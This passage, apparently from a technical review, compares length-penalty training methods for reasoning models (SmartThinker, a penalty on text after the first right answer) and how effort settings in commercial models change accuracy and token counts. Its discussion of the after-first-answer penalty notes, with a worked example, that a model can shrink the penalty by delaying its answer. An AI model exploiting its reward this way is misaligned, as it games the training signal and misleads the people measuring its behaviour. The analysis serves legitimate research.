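Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SmartThinker* that a length penalty with a fixed weight can discourage correct answers. Training typically samples a group of attempts at each problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose three attempts are right, with 1,000, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and a fourth is wrong after 6,000. If right answers earn 1 minus 0.2 for every 1,000 tokens, and wrong answers earn 0, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.45. Training then discourages the 4,000-token attempt, although it was right and a hard problem may need reasoning of that kind.

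SmartThinker instead estimates a target length for each problem. It assumes that the lengths of all attempts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and that the lengths of right attempts follow another with mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an attempt of a given length is right is proportional to the ratio of the second curve to the first. If right attempts vary less in length than attempts overall, this ratio peaks at

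$$\ell^*=\mu_2-(\mu_1-\mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}.$$

In the example, the means are 3,000 and 2,000 tokens and the variances are 4.5 million and 2 million, so the target is 1,200 tokens. Only right attempts longer than the target lose any reward, in proportion to the excess. The method also sets the weight separately for each problem,

$$\lambda=\frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\operatorname{mean}(r^{\text{len}})-\min(r^{\text{len}})},$$

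where $p_{\text{err}}$ is the share of wrong attempts. This is the largest weight that keeps every right attempt at or above the group's average. The 4,000-token attempt now scores 0.67, exactly the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

If a model solves a problem on every attempt, $p_{\text{err}}$ and therefore $\lambda$ are zero, so the method gives the model no incentive to shorten its reasoning on that problem. Reasoning on such problems tends to be the most redundant. Traces on MATH-500 still got much shorter, so the habit of writing shorter traces must carry over from other problems. The target is a very noisy estimate of the best length because it is based on only eight attempts per problem.

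Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a study from Amazon, penalize only the text after the first right answer. If a response that ends correctly has $L(y)$ tokens and first states the right answer after $L(y_{\text{first}})$ of them, its reward is

$$R=R_C-\lambda\,\frac{L(y)-L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)},$$

where $R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format and $\lambda$ is 1. A model that corrects an earlier mistake pays no penalty for the correction. Before this stage, they fine-tune the model on its shortest right attempts or on traces without the usual closing summary.

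The penalty depends on when the answer appears in the text. Lorup found that this is usually much later than when the model could first give the answer, so the penalty directly targets only a small part of the excess reasoning. A model can also reduce the penalty by delaying its answer. A 1,000-token response that states the answer halfway through loses 0.5, but the same reasoning with the answer held back until token 950 loses 0.05. Total length fell in the experiments, so the models did more than postpone their answers.

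The table compares results before and after training. "Shortest right attempt" refers to ShorterBetter, an earlier method that uses the length of the shortest right attempt as its target. The results for the penalty after the first right answer come from the version that starts with summary-free traces.

| Length reward | Model | Tests | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Four in mathematics | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
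| Hard limit | QwQ-32B | Four in mathematics | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |
| Shortest right attempt | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Three in mathematics | 8,463 → 3,491 | 73.1% → 68.3% |
| SmartThinker | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Three in mathematics | 8,463 → 5,382 | 73.1% → 74.5% |
| SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Three in mathematics | 13,040 → 7,747 | 88.5% → 89.0% |
| After first right answer | Qwen3-8B | Seven, mixed | 8,298 → 5,918 | 69.9% → 68.7% |
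| After first right answer | Qwen3-32B | Seven, mixed | 7,294 → 4,372 | 74.8% → 72.2% |

SmartThinker clearly saves tokens, but its gains in accuracy may be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 35.0% to 40.8%, or seven more correct answers out of 120. The per-problem target also has little advantage over a flat limit. In Hu and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SmartThinker scored 61.9% with 5,169 tokens, and the first round of ThinkPrune scored 61.0% with 4,802.

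Jayabahu and Adeleke argue that no reward for a whole response can teach a model where to stop, because a single number doesn't identify which of several thousand tokens were unnecessary. Their own length penalties saved at most 6% of tokens, mainly in the longest traces. But SmartThinker saved 36% on the same base model, so their small savings probably came more from their training setup than from a general limit of such rewards.

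The Amazon results show that a model trained to reason more briefly may check its answers less. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-8B checked a right answer seven times before training and not at all afterwards. Rakotonirina and colleagues also noticed fewer checks that used a different method, which are more likely to catch a mistake than repeating the same calculation. They think this may explain some of the lost accuracy.

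### Letting users choose the length

Many commercial models have effort settings, which let an experimenter vary the effort level while keeping the questions the same. This avoids a weakness of most comparisons between complete traces. However, the setting may change more than length, such as how the model approaches a problem.

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index is a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The token counts come from *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* and are for a single request to draw a picture in code.

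| Effort | Index score | ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | Tokens for one drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 17.5% | 1,906 |
| Medium | 52 | 38.6% | 2,560 |
| High | 55 | 54.8% | 3,671 |
| Extra high | 55 | 59.3% | 6,766 |
| Max | 57 | 62.7% | 12,638 |

Most of the gain on the index comes between low and medium effort. On ARC-AGI-3, accuracy keeps rising past medium effort only in the standard setup, where just the notes the model saves carry over between requests. When software also preserved its reasoning, the model scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at max. In the standard setup, the whole test cost less at max effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), presumably because the model needed fewer moves.

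The benefit of more reasoning also depends on how well a model already does. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right dictionary meaning for a word. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Grok 4.3's score fell from 93.1% to 92.9%.

A higher effort setting can also lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) tests models on reconstructing sequences of six physical events. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% at low effort to 67.0% at medium and 74.0% at high. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 15.5% at low effort to 21.5% at medium, then fell to 8.0% at high. On 200 questions, that drop is too large to be chance. But Gemini used only 9% more reasoning tokens at high effort than at medium, so the extra length is unlikely to be the main cause.

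The same effort setting can produce very different amounts of text in different models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at max effort matched the index score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at max with about a third of the tokens, 27,000 per task against 78,000. The gap was wider in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in running experiments. Claude Opus reached the level of Astra's default setting only at its own two highest settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens.
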